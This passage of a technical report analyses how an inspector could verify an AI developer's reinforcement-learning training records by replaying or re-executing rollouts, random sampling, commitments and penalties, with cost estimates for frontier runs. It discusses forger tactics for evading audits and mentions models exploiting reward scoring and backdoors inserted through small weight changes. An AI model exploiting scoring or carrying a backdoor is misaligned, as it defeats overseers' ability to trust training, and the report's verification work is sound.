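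Sandbox failures in real runs complicate the check because, like time limits, they give a dishonest developer an excuse to discard unwanted rollouts. In one of Amazon's four groups of runs, only 69.5% of recorded attempts obtained a sandbox, so missing rollouts would not be suspicious in themselves. The verifier would need the sandbox service's logs to tell whether a failure was real.

Second, a sandbox may outlive the training step it started in. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes a run in which unfinished rollouts resumed after the weights had changed, in sandboxes with files left half edited under the old weights. To repeat such a rollout, the verifier has to start from the rollout's first command, even if that command belongs to an earlier step.

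### Replay and re-execution

Replay means running prefill over an agentic rollout with the recorded tool replies in place. It needs no sandbox, but it trusts those replies.

To check the replies by re-execution, the verifier starts a sandbox from the original image, runs the recorded commands in order and compares each reply with the recorded one. Because the commands come from the record, a harmless difference in one reply doesn't change the next command. The verifier must still decide which differences to ignore, such as those in dates, process IDs and running times.

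Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss tested this idea on games before it became relevant to language models. Their 2022 paper, *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, proposes storing a "minimal trace", which contains only the environment's initial settings, its random seed and the agent's actions. If the environment is deterministic, anyone can replay the actions to recover every screen image and reward.

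They trained an agent on the Atari game Pong for a million steps. The full record took up 94 gigabytes, and the minimal trace took up 8 megabytes. Re-simulating the games took only 321 seconds, or 6% of the 5,319 seconds of training, mainly because many games could run in parallel. Across the environments they tested, re-simulation took 0.7% to 22% of the training time. One environment, a simulated walking robot, was not fully deterministic, and rounding errors changed 5 of 100 re-simulations.

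Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues point out that a minimal trace cannot show who chose the actions, since a person could have written them by hand. The forward-pass check addresses this weakness for language models.

Saving storage matters less for language-model agents, because text takes much less space than video. The largest rollout sent for scoring in *RollArt*'s evaluation was 5.2 megabytes. Even at that size, a million rollouts would take only 5.2 terabytes. A developer can therefore record every reply, and the verifier can choose later which ones to test.

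### Environments that cannot be repeated

Re-simulating Pong works because the next screen depends only on the stored settings and the actions. The page a live website returns also depends on the time, its owner's changes and what other people are doing, none of which the developer can record in full. A second visit may therefore return a different page even if the developer recorded the first visit honestly. Some actions also have lasting effects, so repeating them could send another message or place another order.

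External services have similar problems. A search engine updates its index, and the provider of a commercial language model may withdraw the version that served as the judge. Repeating calls can also be expensive. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that many tools charge for each call or limit the number of calls. Even a coding task can become impossible to repeat if it depends on a file that someone else hosts. Amazon's team once could not create some sandboxes because an image had expired from the registry that stored it.

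Human raters cannot repeat a judgement independently, because they may remember the first one, and they may also change their minds. The verifier could ask new raters to score a sample and check whether they agree with the original scores as much as honest raters agree with each other. This could reveal widespread falsification, but it could not confirm any single score. The problem is smaller if the developer uses human ratings only to train a reward model before RL begins. The developer can then commit to the ratings and the reward model's weights, and the verifier can recompute every score the reward model gave during RL.

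A developer who expects an inspection could avoid live services by training on saved copies of websites or by using another language model to simulate the tool. Kumar and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K2 simulated tools this way. The verifier could then apply the forward-pass check to the simulated replies. For services that have to remain live, the verifier would have to rely on replay. Timestamped hashes of the data centre's network traffic could show when a reply arrived, but not that it came from a genuine service.

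### A coding task with 50 tool calls

Consider a coding task in which the model makes 50 tool calls and the developer then runs a test suite on the result. Chen and colleagues saw the number of calls per rollout rise from 20 to 51 during one run, so 50 is realistic. The estimate uses these times and prices:

- Each tool call takes 2 seconds (assumed).
- Starting a sandbox takes 17 seconds, including the image download (measured by Yan and colleagues).
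- The final tests take 90 seconds (assumed, from the estimate of one to two minutes per grading).
- Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the sandbox partway through the task, takes 5 seconds (assumed).
- A sandbox costs $0.20 an hour (the higher of the two list-price estimates).
- The original run used $0.35 of GPU time per rollout. This is the cost of Amazon's 21,407 GPU-hours at the list price of $20.08 an hour, divided by 1.24 million rollouts.

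Fully re-executing a rollout takes 17 + 50 × 2 + 90 = 207 seconds and costs 1.15 cents. Replay takes no sandbox time. The cost of executing 5% of the calls depends on how the verifier chooses them.

| Method | Average sandbox time per rollout | Cost per million rollouts | Share of the run's GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-execution | 207 seconds | $11,500 | 3.3% |
| Replay only | 0 | $0 | 0% |
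| Replay, with 5% of calls executed from scratch | 89 seconds | $4,900 | 1.4% |
| Replay, with 5% of calls executed from snapshots | 17.5 seconds | $970 | 0.3% |
| Replay, with 5% of rollouts executed in full | 10 seconds | $575 | 0.2% |

Five percent of 50 calls is 2.5, so the verifier would pick two calls in half of the rollouts and three in the others. But a call's output can depend on every earlier change to the files, so the verifier has to run every call up to the last one it picked. On average that is the 36th call, so the verifier runs 72% of the calls to test 5% of them.

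The verifier could skip the earlier commands if it had a snapshot of the sandbox from just before each chosen call. The developer would have to save these snapshots during the run, and the table leaves out the cost of storing them. Kumar and colleagues' system saves a snapshot only when repeating the call would take longer than saving and restoring the sandbox. The developer could also supply a false snapshot, for example one with a planted file that makes the repeated call return an invented reply.

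Picking 5% of the rollouts and executing each one in full is safer and uses fewer resources. This tests the same number of calls on average, needs no snapshots, and also repeats the final tests.

Checking the model's side of a step took 33% of the original machine time at the assumed rates. Re-executing all the sandboxes as well would raise the verifier's cost for that step to about 37% of the original GPU cost. If each call took 20 seconds, as in some of Kumar and colleagues' terminal tasks, re-executing everything would take 1,107 seconds and cost about 6 cents per rollout. That is 18% of the original GPU cost, and re-executing only 5% of the rollouts would reduce it to 0.9%.

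## How many steps must be sampled to catch a false record

The number of random checks a verifier needs depends mainly on the share of steps the developer falsified, and hardly at all on the length of the run. A few hundred checks cover a tiny fraction of the steps in a long pretraining run, but can cover a large fraction of an RL stage with only a few thousand steps.

### The detection formula

Suppose a fraction *f* of the steps have false records, and checking a false step always exposes it. One random check lands on an honest step with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* checks all land on honest steps with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false step is therefore

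*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ,

and the number of checks needed for a given *P* is ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up.

| Falsified fraction *f* | Checks for 90% detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |

To have a 95% chance of catching a false step, the verifier must sample about 3/*f* steps, where *f* is the fraction of steps that are false. One confirmed false step is enough to show that the developer lied, so the verifier doesn't need to measure *f*.

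The formula allows the verifier to draw the same step twice, which a real verifier would avoid. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the verifier checks *n* different ones, the chance of catching at least one is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, apply this version to a fine-tuning run of 200 steps. Ten checks have a 5% chance of catching a single false step, a 23% chance if five steps are false and a 41% chance if ten are. The simpler formula gives 40% for the last case, so the difference is small unless the verifier checks a large part of the run.

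In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) found that the simpler formula roughly matched the detection rates measured in experiments on three small neural networks.

### Committing to the record before the draw

Both formulas assume that the developer commits to the record before anyone knows which steps the verifier will check. A developer who knew the sample in advance could run those steps honestly and falsify the rest. The developer therefore hands over hashes of the whole record before the verifier draws the sample.

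The random numbers must also come from outside the record. If the sample were computed from the record's own hash, anyone could confirm the choice, but the developer could also compute the sample and, if it included a false step, change an unimportant detail and try again. With a 95% chance of detection, the developer would need only 20 attempts on average to find a record that passes. Lim and Yong demonstrated this attack on their proofs of model outputs, where each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds for a small model.

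Several protocols therefore use a public source of randomness. Su and colleagues combine the hashes of the committed evidence with a random value published later, such as the hash of a new blockchain block. Xia and colleagues propose a public service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals, and they use the first number published after the developer seals the record. An inspector who receives the hashes directly can also draw the numbers themselves.

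Lim and Yong add that the verifier must accept only one record for each task. Otherwise the developer could register many and present whichever one the draw favoured. The verifier also needs a rule for missing files, because a developer could otherwise avoid a check by claiming to have lost the checkpoints that would expose it.

Storing every checkpoint until the end of a run takes a lot of space. Nguyen and colleagues instead sample after each pass through the data, so the trainer can delete the segments that the verifier did not choose. This reduced checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17. However, if the total number of draws is fixed, a trainer who has seen them all knows that the rest of the run is safe to falsify. The verifier can avoid this by giving every step the same chance of selection, regardless of earlier draws. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20 false steps,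 that chance must be 13.9% per step.

### Checks that miss and false alarms

A check may fail to expose a false step. If it succeeds with probability *d*, the chance of detection becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f* *d*)ⁿ.

If a check catches only half of the false steps it examines, the verifier must sample twice as many steps, 598 instead of 299 at *f* = 1%. If 5% of steps are false and the check catches one in five of the false steps it examines, the verifier must sample 299.

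The value of *d* depends on the forgery. With Token-DiFR, for example, it should be close to 1 for an entirely fabricated rollout but lower for one with a single altered token. Nguyen and colleagues state their guarantee only for segments that are entirely fabricated. The formula also assumes that each check has an independent chance *d* of detecting the forgery. If a forger has learned to keep every deviation within the verifier's tolerance, *d* is zero and more checks will not catch the forgery.

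The verifier can raise *d* by narrowing the tolerance, but it will then reject more honest steps. If an honest step fails with probability *α*, an honest run produces at least one false alarm in *n* checks with probability 1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ. If *α* is 0.5%, the upper limit that Su and colleagues reported for their gradient comparison, an honest run has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 59 checks and a 78% chance in 299.

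Jia and colleagues describe the same effect from the prover's side. The chance that an honest record passes is the product of its chances at each check, so it falls as the verifier adds checks. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1% over 299 checks, the verifier would have to limit the false-alarm rate of each check to about 1 in 30,000.

Repeating a failed check is easier. Choi and colleagues suggest retraining a suspicious segment several times to see whether the recorded weights are a clear outlier. If the noise is independent between attempts, an honest step has a 0.0025% chance of failing twice in a row at *α* = 0.5%, and an honest run has only a 0.7% chance of at least one such double failure in 299 checks. Repetition doesn't help when the cause is systematic, such as a different software version, because the honest step then fails every time.

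Exact replay removes the need for a tolerance, so any difference is evidence of a false record or a mismatched setup. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, although these runs updated only a small set of added weights.

### Why a run with few steps pays a larger share

The next table gives the number of different steps the verifier must check for 95% detection in runs of three illustrative lengths, with the share of the run in brackets.

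| Falsified fraction | 200,000 pretraining steps | 2,000 RL steps | 200 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 298 (0.15%) | 277 (14%) | 155 (78%) |
| 5% | 59 (0.03%) | 58 (2.9%) | 51 (26%) |
| 10% | 29 (0.01%) | 29 (1.5%) | 27 (14%) |

The number of checks changes little between the first two columns, but the share of the run they cover increases about a hundredfold. If the verifier repeats each sampled step in full, its overhead is roughly that share of the run's compute. To detect falsification of 1% of the steps, it would need 0.15% of the pretraining run's compute but 14% of the RL stage's. RL stages have few steps because each step is large. INTELLECT-2, for example, used 4,096 rollouts per step.

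The share of steps the verifier must check depends on the number of false steps, *k*. A 95% chance of detection requires checking roughly 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) of the run, which is 95% for one false step, 26% for ten, 14% for 20 and 3% for 100. One percent of the long pretraining run is 2,000 steps, whereas 1% of the RL stage is only 20. If a developer falsified 20 steps of the pretraining run, the verifier would have to check 14% of that run too.

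The inspector therefore has to decide how much false training would be enough to matter. In the running example, 20 large RL steps might teach a model something useful about agentic tasks, while 20 of 200,000 pretraining steps would probably make little difference.

### Sampling inside the steps

The verifier can test a single rollout without repeating the whole RL step. At 4,096 rollouts per step, the 2,000-step stage contains about 8.2 million rollouts. If 1% of them are false, checking 299 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. That is less than 0.004% of the rollouts, whereas checking whole steps would require sampling 14% of them for the same chance of detection if 1% of steps were false.

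The verifier can even look for a single step in which the developer fabricated every rollout. That step contains 0.05% of the run's rollouts, so the verifier has to sample 5,990 rollouts, or 0.07% of the total. Checking these with forward passes takes less than 0.01% of the RL stage's machine time. But the sample would come from about 1,900 of the 2,000 steps, and the verifier has to load the weights for each one.

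A verifier could visit fewer steps and test several rollouts in each. If a fraction *f*ₛ of the steps contain false rollouts, and a fraction *f*ᵣ of the rollouts in those steps are false, then testing *m* rollouts in each of *n* steps gives

*P* = 1 − [1 − *f*ₛ (1 − (1 − *f*ᵣ)ᵐ)]ⁿ.

Suppose that 5% of the steps are affected and a fifth of the rollouts in them are false, so that 1% of all rollouts are false. If the verifier tests ten rollouts per step, it needs 66 steps, or 660 rollouts. If it draws rollouts from the whole run instead, it needs 299, but it would have to load checkpoints for about 278 steps. Sampling by step therefore requires about twice as many rollouts but about a quarter as many checkpoints.

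Testing every rollout in one step would be a poor plan because it shows nothing about the other steps. Lim and Yong make a similar point about their system, which can pack 12 customers' requests into one proof. The requests share one random sample, so they do not count as 12 independent audits.

Rollout tests don't show whether the developer updated the weights using only the recorded text, so the verifier also has to replay the update in a sample of steps. The replay can start from the recorded rollouts, so it takes about a third of the step's original machine time at the rates assumed earlier. If 5% or more of the updates are false, replaying 58 of them gives the verifier a 95% chance of catching at least one false update.

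| What the developer falsified | Random rollout tests | Replayed updates |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the rollouts | Detect it | Miss it, because the update follows from the false text |
| Hidden training data or altered settings | Miss it | Detect it in the sampled steps |
| Rewards | Miss it unless the verifier rescores the rollouts | Miss it unless the verifier rescores the rollouts |
| Choice of rollouts to discard | Miss it unless the verifier applies the declared rule | Miss it unless the verifier applies the declared rule |

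A forger will choose the kind of falsification the verifier tests least. The developer in the example could record genuine mathematics rollouts for every step and add hidden agentic training to 20 updates. All the rollouts would pass, and an inspector who replayed 58 updates would have only a 45% chance of including at least one of the 20. The smaller sample of updates provides less protection than the rollout tests, so the inspector still needs 277 replays if 20 false updates would matter.

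The verifier may also be able to check the update in parts. The fine-tuning system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* splits the computation into blocks that a client can check separately. The client needs to check only one block per training step to detect a substituted model, and only the block where the data enter to detect hidden or poisoned data.

### Deviations confined to one segment

Random sampling works worst when the developer puts all the false training into one segment. The chance of detection is then the share of segments that the verifier checks. In Choi and colleagues' run of 18 segments, one random check would find the false segment 5.6% of the time.

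In a more extreme example from Jia and colleagues, a thief who has stolen a finished model can briefly train an unrelated one and splice the two histories together, leaving only one false transition. Their image classifier trained for 200 passes of 390 steps each. A verifier that checked 200 random steps, an average of one per pass, would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the splice. Baker and colleagues likewise consider random re-runs unlikely to reveal splices.

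Longer segments let the developer concentrate the false steps in fewer segments. Suppose the developer falsifies 20 of 2,000 RL steps and saves a checkpoint every ten steps, which gives 200 segments. If each false step is in a different segment, the verifier has to replay 27 segments, or 270 steps. If the developer packs the false steps into two segments, the verifier has to replay 155 segments, or 1,550 steps. With a checkpoint after every step, 277 single-step checks are enough in both cases.

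When checkpoints are far apart, Choi and colleagues suggest having the developer repeat a chosen segment on its own machines and save more checkpoints. The verifier can then apply the same tests to the shorter segments, and keep dividing them until one is short enough for it to repeat. This reduces the work of checking each segment but does not improve the chance of choosing one that contains a false record.

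#### Cheap tests on every segment

Choi and colleagues' partial answer is to let their low-compute tests, which cover every segment, decide which ones to retrain. Their protocol retrains a segment if any of these signs appears:

- The model does not remember the segment's declared data better than other training data.
- The memorisation test suggests that the developer skipped part of the declared data.
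- The loss on held-out text jumps instead of changing smoothly.
- The weights moved much further, or much less far, than in neighbouring segments.

Splicing two training histories together produces a large jump in the weights. The forger can hide the jump by inserting invented checkpoints between the two histories, but these checkpoints show no sign of memorizing the declared data. The protocol also retrains some randomly chosen segments, because if the developer added hidden data to every segment, all the weight changes would be larger than they should be and none would stand out.

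Together, the two methods make a false record harder to hide, because training that packs a lot of change into a few segments leaves a visible jump, and training spread over many segments is likely to be in the random sample. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a small number of segments. They also warn that a developer might shrink a suspicious change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported, and that small weight changes can be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

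Only some of these tests carry over to RL. A verifier can compute the size of the weight change for every RL step, because this requires only the checkpoints. A verifier could not apply the memorisation tests unchanged, because Choi and colleagues developed them for ordinary next-token training, and an RL update also makes the tokens of unsuccessful rollouts less likely.

RL records allow other tests that take little compute. A verifier can rescore every mathematics answer, look for gaps in the numbered seeds and apply the declared discarding rule to the whole run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a developer checking its own RL records on a similar scale. Every one to three days, the developer examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions from 147 environments for impossible rewards, suspicious tool calls and clusters of identical scores, and confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it.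 These audits were meant to find faults and models exploiting the scoring, not developer dishonesty, but an inspector could run similar searches.

### Random steps or the largest updates

Jia and colleagues' rule of checking the largest weight changes would have caught the spliced history with only one check per pass, because the false transition was much larger than any genuine update.

A forger who knows the rule can get around it. If the verifier checks the five largest updates in each pass, the forger can make five genuine updates with a very high learning rate, and the verifier will check only those. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest checking more updates, adding some random ones, or periodically testing the model's performance, which such large updates would probably damage.

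Xia and colleagues measured how much a mixed method saves. The method ranks steps by the change in the loss and the size of the weight update, then draws part of the sample from the highest-ranked steps and the rest from the whole run. In three runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the highest-ranked group contained 9 of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 steps in which the developer had skipped the update.

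For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the mixed method reduced the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. In a test with skipped updates, it increased the time by 38% because the verifier checked steps that looked unusual but were honest. Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of which steps were false to set the number of checks, but a real verifier would not know this.

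The developer also supplies the figures that determine the ranking, and it can make false ones look ordinary. Only the random part of the sample guarantees a given chance of catching a careful forger. If the inspector of the 2,000-step RL stage moved half of its 277 checks to suspicious steps, and the forger had made the false steps look ordinary, the chance of catching 20 false steps would fall from 95% to 76%. Checks of suspicious steps are therefore worth adding to the random checks needed to reach the target, but they can't replace them.

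### How penalties reduce the number of checks

Shavit's "covert adversary" breaks a rule only if it expects to get away with it. Such a developer may be deterred by much less than a 95% chance of detection. Suppose a violation is worth *g* to the developer if it succeeds and costs a penalty *c* if the verifier detects it. The violation has a positive expected value only if (1 − *P*)*g* is greater than *Pc*, so the verifier can deter it with

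*P* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *c*).

| Penalty compared with the gain | Detection chance needed | Checks at *f* = 1% | Checks at *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 69 | 14 |
| 4 times | 20% | 23 | 5 |
| 9 times | 10% | 11 | 3 |

If the penalty is nine times the gain, the inspector needs to check 11 steps instead of 299. Those 11 steps are about half a percent of the 2,000-step RL stage.

The developer also chooses *f*, and falsifying fewer steps may bring a smaller gain. If the gain is proportional to *f* and falsifying the whole run would be worth *b*, any number of checks above *b*/*c* makes cheating unprofitable at every value of *f*. A smaller violation is harder to detect, but its value falls in the same proportion. This result fails if the first few steps of hidden training bring most of the benefit, which could happen if the model already has most of the skills it needs.

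Penalties are a weaker substitute for detection when the developer is a state or a state-backed company. Cheating could bring a lasting military advantage, and other countries may not be able to impose a penalty several times as large as that gain. High penalties also make false alarms more harmful, so the verifier needs stronger confirmation before it accuses anyone. If the developer is not deterred, a 10% chance of detection leaves nine out of ten violations unnoticed. Repeated inspections improve these odds. A developer that cheats in seven successive runs, each with an independent 10% chance of detection, has a 52% chance of being caught at least once.

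### Sampling chips instead of steps

Shavit uses the same kind of calculation to find training runs that a developer has not declared at all. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for the weight hashes that the firmware has logged. To find at least one incriminating hash with probability *p*, they must inspect

*s* ≥ [ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (*H*/(*aTC*)) (1 − e^(−*λTₘ*))) ] × *Tₘ*/*T*

chips in every monitoring period of *Tₘ* days. Here *C* is the number of chips the developer owns, *a* is the number of operations a chip performs per day, *H* is the size of the hidden run in operations and *T* is its length in days. Each chip saves *λ* hashes per day on average. (Shavit writes *f* for this rate.)

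The fraction *H*/(*aTC*) is the share of the developer's chips that the hidden run occupies. Multiplying it by the chance that one of those chips saved a hash during the period gives the chance that one inspection succeeds, which corresponds to *f* in the detection formula. The final factor, *Tₘ*/*T*, divides the inspections among the periods in the run.

One row of Shavit's table concerns a projected model with 280 billion parameters that takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. This would occupy 314 H100 chips for a year. With one hash every ten days on average and a 90% detection target, inspectors would have to examine 7 chips a year if the developer owned 1,000, 771 if it owned 100,000 and 77,200 if it owned 10 million. (The caption gives *T* as 30 days, but the figures match a run of one year with monthly inspections.)

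The hidden run occupies 314 chips however many the developer owns, so inspectors always have to examine about 0.8% of the total, and the number of inspections grows with the number of chips. Similarly, a verifier looking for 20 false steps has to check about 14% of a run of any length. A larger hidden run is easier to find because it occupies more chips.

Shavit calculated that using fewer chips for longer would lower the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors would have more opportunities to examine each chip. For a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the method would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

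## The total for a frontier-scale post-training run

A verifier can catch widespread falsification in a 5,000-step RL stage by using between 0.1% and 1.2% of the stage's compute. Reaching the same confidence could take 45% if the stage has 500 steps and only a few are false. These figures come from a worked example with round numbers, because the leading AI companies say little about the size of their RL runs.

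### How large current RL runs are

The most detailed public accounts describe fairly small runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours on 80 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, 64 of which generated rollouts. A 100,000 GPU-hour run on 80 chips takes 52 days. Each step used 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 problems. The paper also gives a figure for R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

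Two smaller projects, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), published both GPU-hours and step counts. Each started from an existing model, so the table's comparisons leave out the original pretraining.

| RL run | GPU-hours | Steps | RL compared with other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* | 100,000 | Not given | Not given |
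| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 100,000 | Not given | 3.75% of pretraining |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 763 | 40 | 1.5% of the project's earlier stages |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, two models | 1,697 | 400 and 300 | 5.2 times the project's other stages |

RL's share of training therefore varies widely. It may be largest at companies that build coding agents. According to Digital Applied (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, said that post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the underlying model. Cursor has since announced a larger model, trained from scratch with ten times as much total compute, on a cluster equivalent to a million H100 chips. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for researchers with fewer resources.

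No leading closed developer has published the GPU-hours, steps and rollouts per step of a frontier RL run. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed how well successive Anthropic models predict text, but that measure does not depend on the RL stage. The research institute Epoch AI calls the public data on RL scaling thin, and thinks RL has probably become much more compute-efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

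One recent disclosure allows a rough upper estimate. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this figure includes post-training, but a commenter there points out that the largest Claude models could still exceed it.

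The number of GPU-hours depends on what fraction of their peak rate the chips achieve. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20% for RL, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining. At those RL rates, an H100 performs between 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 7.2 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per hour. If training a model took 10²⁶ operations in total and RL accounted for 4% of them, about R1-Zero's proportion, the RL stage would take 6 to 22 million H100-hours. If RL accounted for half, it would take 70 to 280 million.

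The base case below uses 10 million GPU-hours, near the lower end of that range. Beam's RL system, which has 10,496 GPUs, would take 40 days to use that much. There is even less evidence about the number of steps, so the estimate covers both 5,000 and 500.

### The overhead formula

Suppose the verifier checks *n* of a run's *M* steps, and checking a step takes a fraction *c* of the compute that running it took. The verification overhead is then

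*V* = (*n*/*M*) × *c* + *E* + *F*,

where *E* is the cost of re-running environments and *F* is the fixed cost of storage and a trusted cluster, both as fractions of what the run cost.

For full regeneration, *c* is about 1, whether generation took half of the step or nine tenths of it. The same is true of re-running a pretraining step. Slow generation therefore increases the GPU-hours an RL check takes, but hardly changes the check's percentage of the training run's compute.

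Suppose rollouts take two thirds of a run of 10 million GPU-hours, and log-probabilities and updates take the other 3.3 million. If longer rollouts raised the rollout share to 90% and the other work stayed the same, the run would take 33 million GPU-hours. Regenerating 59 of 5,000 steps would then take 393,000 GPU-hours instead of 118,000, but this would still be 1.2% of the run. Checking the recorded rollouts with forward passes would take about 39,000 GPU-hours in both cases, so its share of the run would fall from 0.39% to 0.12%.

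### A base case of 10 million GPU-hours

With 5,000 steps, each step takes 2,000 GPU-hours. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the whole run costs $15 million to $30 million.

For a 95% chance of catching at least one false step, the verifier needs 59 checks if 5% of the steps are false and 299 if 1% are. Regenerating 59 steps in full takes 1.2% of the run's compute and costs $177,000 to $354,000. Regenerating 299 takes 6% and costs $0.9 million to $1.8 million. (If the verifier never draws the same step twice, 290 checks are enough, which lowers the 6% to 5.8%.)

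Checking a step with a forward pass takes 33% of the step's machine time if rollouts took two thirds of that time, and 10% if they took 90%. This reduces the overhead to 0.12–0.39% for checking 59 steps and 0.6–2% for checking 299.

The next table varies one or two inputs at a time. It leaves out storage and the trusted cluster, and assumes that checking a false step always exposes it. The rollout share is 67% unless a row says otherwise.

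| Case | 5% of steps false | 1% of steps false |
|---|---|---|
| **5,000 steps** | 59 checks | 299 checks |
| Full regeneration | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Forward-pass check, rollout share 50% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Forward-pass check, rollout share 67% | 0.39% | 2.0% |
| Forward-pass check, rollout share 90% | 0.12% | 0.6% |
| Forward-pass check, rollout share 95% | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| Forward-pass check, all sandboxes re-run, 2-second tool calls | 0.43% | 2.2% |
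| Forward-pass check, all sandboxes re-run, 20-second tool calls | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Full regeneration, with Detent's slowdown | 7–14% | 12–20% |
| Full regeneration, with the slowdown of SGLang's deterministic mode | 18–39% | 24–45% |
| **500 steps** | 56 checks | 225 checks |
| Full regeneration | 11% | 45% |
| Forward-pass check, rollout share 67% | 3.7% | 15% |
| Forward-pass check, rollout share 90% | 1.1% | 4.5% |

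#### Why the number of false steps matters most

The number of false steps the inspector must be able to catch has the largest effect of any input. One percent of the steps is 50 in a run of 5,000 but only five in a run of 500. As that number falls from 250 to 5 across the table, full regeneration rises from 1.2% to 45% of the run, a 38-fold increase. Raising the rollout share from 50% to 95% lowers the overhead, by a factor of ten at most.

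When steps are larger, an inspector has to sample a larger share of them to catch the same amount of false training. For example, 100,000 GPU-hours is fifty steps of the longer run but only five of the shorter one, so the inspector has to sample 5.8% of the steps in the longer run and 45% in the shorter one.

Testing individual rollouts avoids much of this. If the developer fabricated all the text in five of the 500 steps, testing 299 rollouts chosen at random would probably find some of it. In a similar example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing misreporting that affects 0.1% of records. If the base case had 4,096 rollouts per step, as *INTELLECT-2* did, testing 3,200 of them would take about 125 GPU-hours, not counting the time to load the weights.

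Checking the updates, where the developer could hide training on other data, takes the most compute. If each step has several optimiser updates, the verifier can sample smaller units. *INTELLECT-2* made eight updates per step, so a 500-step run would have 4,000. If all the updates in five steps were false, the verifier could sample 288 updates, or 7.2% of the total, instead of 45% of the steps. But if the developer falsified only five individual updates, the verifier would have to sample 45% of the updates. The developer would also have to save or recompute a checkpoint from just before each sampled update.

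#### Environments

Re-running every sandbox in the checked steps adds little to the cost in the table because the estimate for a coding task used expensive GPUs. At Amazon's list price of $20.08 per GPU-hour, two-second tool calls added 3.3% to the cost of a step. At $3.00 per GPU-hour and the same sandbox prices, they would add 22%, and 20-second calls would add about 120%. Re-running the 20-second calls in 59 steps would then cost 1.4% of the run, several times as much as the forward-pass checks.

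The verifier can avoid most of this cost by re-running the sandboxes for only 5% of the rollouts in each checked step. Even with slow calls and cheap GPUs, this reduces the 1.4% to 0.07%. The smaller sample also makes false tool replies easier to miss, so a verifier who suspects them would need to check more rollouts.

#### Reproducible generation

At a rollout share of 67%, the slowdown from Detent would add 0.6 million to 1.3 million GPU-hours to the base case, whereas regenerating 59 steps takes 118,000 GPU-hours. The table counts the slowdown as verification compute, although the developer's own machines do the extra work.

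The slowdown may be smaller in newer systems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* points to DeepSeek-V4, whose developers released deterministic software for a production mixture-of-experts model, reportedly with minimal loss of speed. If a developer already generates rollouts reproducibly for its own reasons, checking them adds no further slowdown, and the overhead of full regeneration returns to 1.2 or 6%. Otherwise, forward-pass checks have clearly lower overhead, but they leave a forger some room within the rounding tolerance.

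### Storing checkpoints and rollouts

Shavit lists three continuing costs of inspection: pausing to save checkpoints, storing the transcript and re-running parts of training. For large models, storing every checkpoint can cost more than re-running the sampled steps.

A checkpoint of a model with one trillion parameters takes up 14 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter for the weights and 12 for a common kind of optimiser state. Saving a checkpoint after each of 5,000 steps would take 70,000 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost $1.4 million a month, or 5 to 9% of what the run's GPU time cost. Keeping them all for several months would cost more than regenerating 299 steps.

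The developer doesn't have to keep every checkpoint if the verifier draws its sample during the run, as in Nguyen and colleagues' method. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar approach for other sensitive data, with the verifier sampling blindly from hashes. Keeping two checkpoints for each selected step reduces storage to 1,652 terabytes for 59 steps and 8,372 terabytes for 299. Monthly storage then costs 0.1 to 0.2% of the run's GPU cost for the smaller sample and 0.6 to 1.1% for the larger one.

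Rollout tests need more checkpoints, but these can leave out the optimiser state. A random sample of 299 rollouts would come from about 290 steps, and the weights for those steps would take up 580 terabytes.

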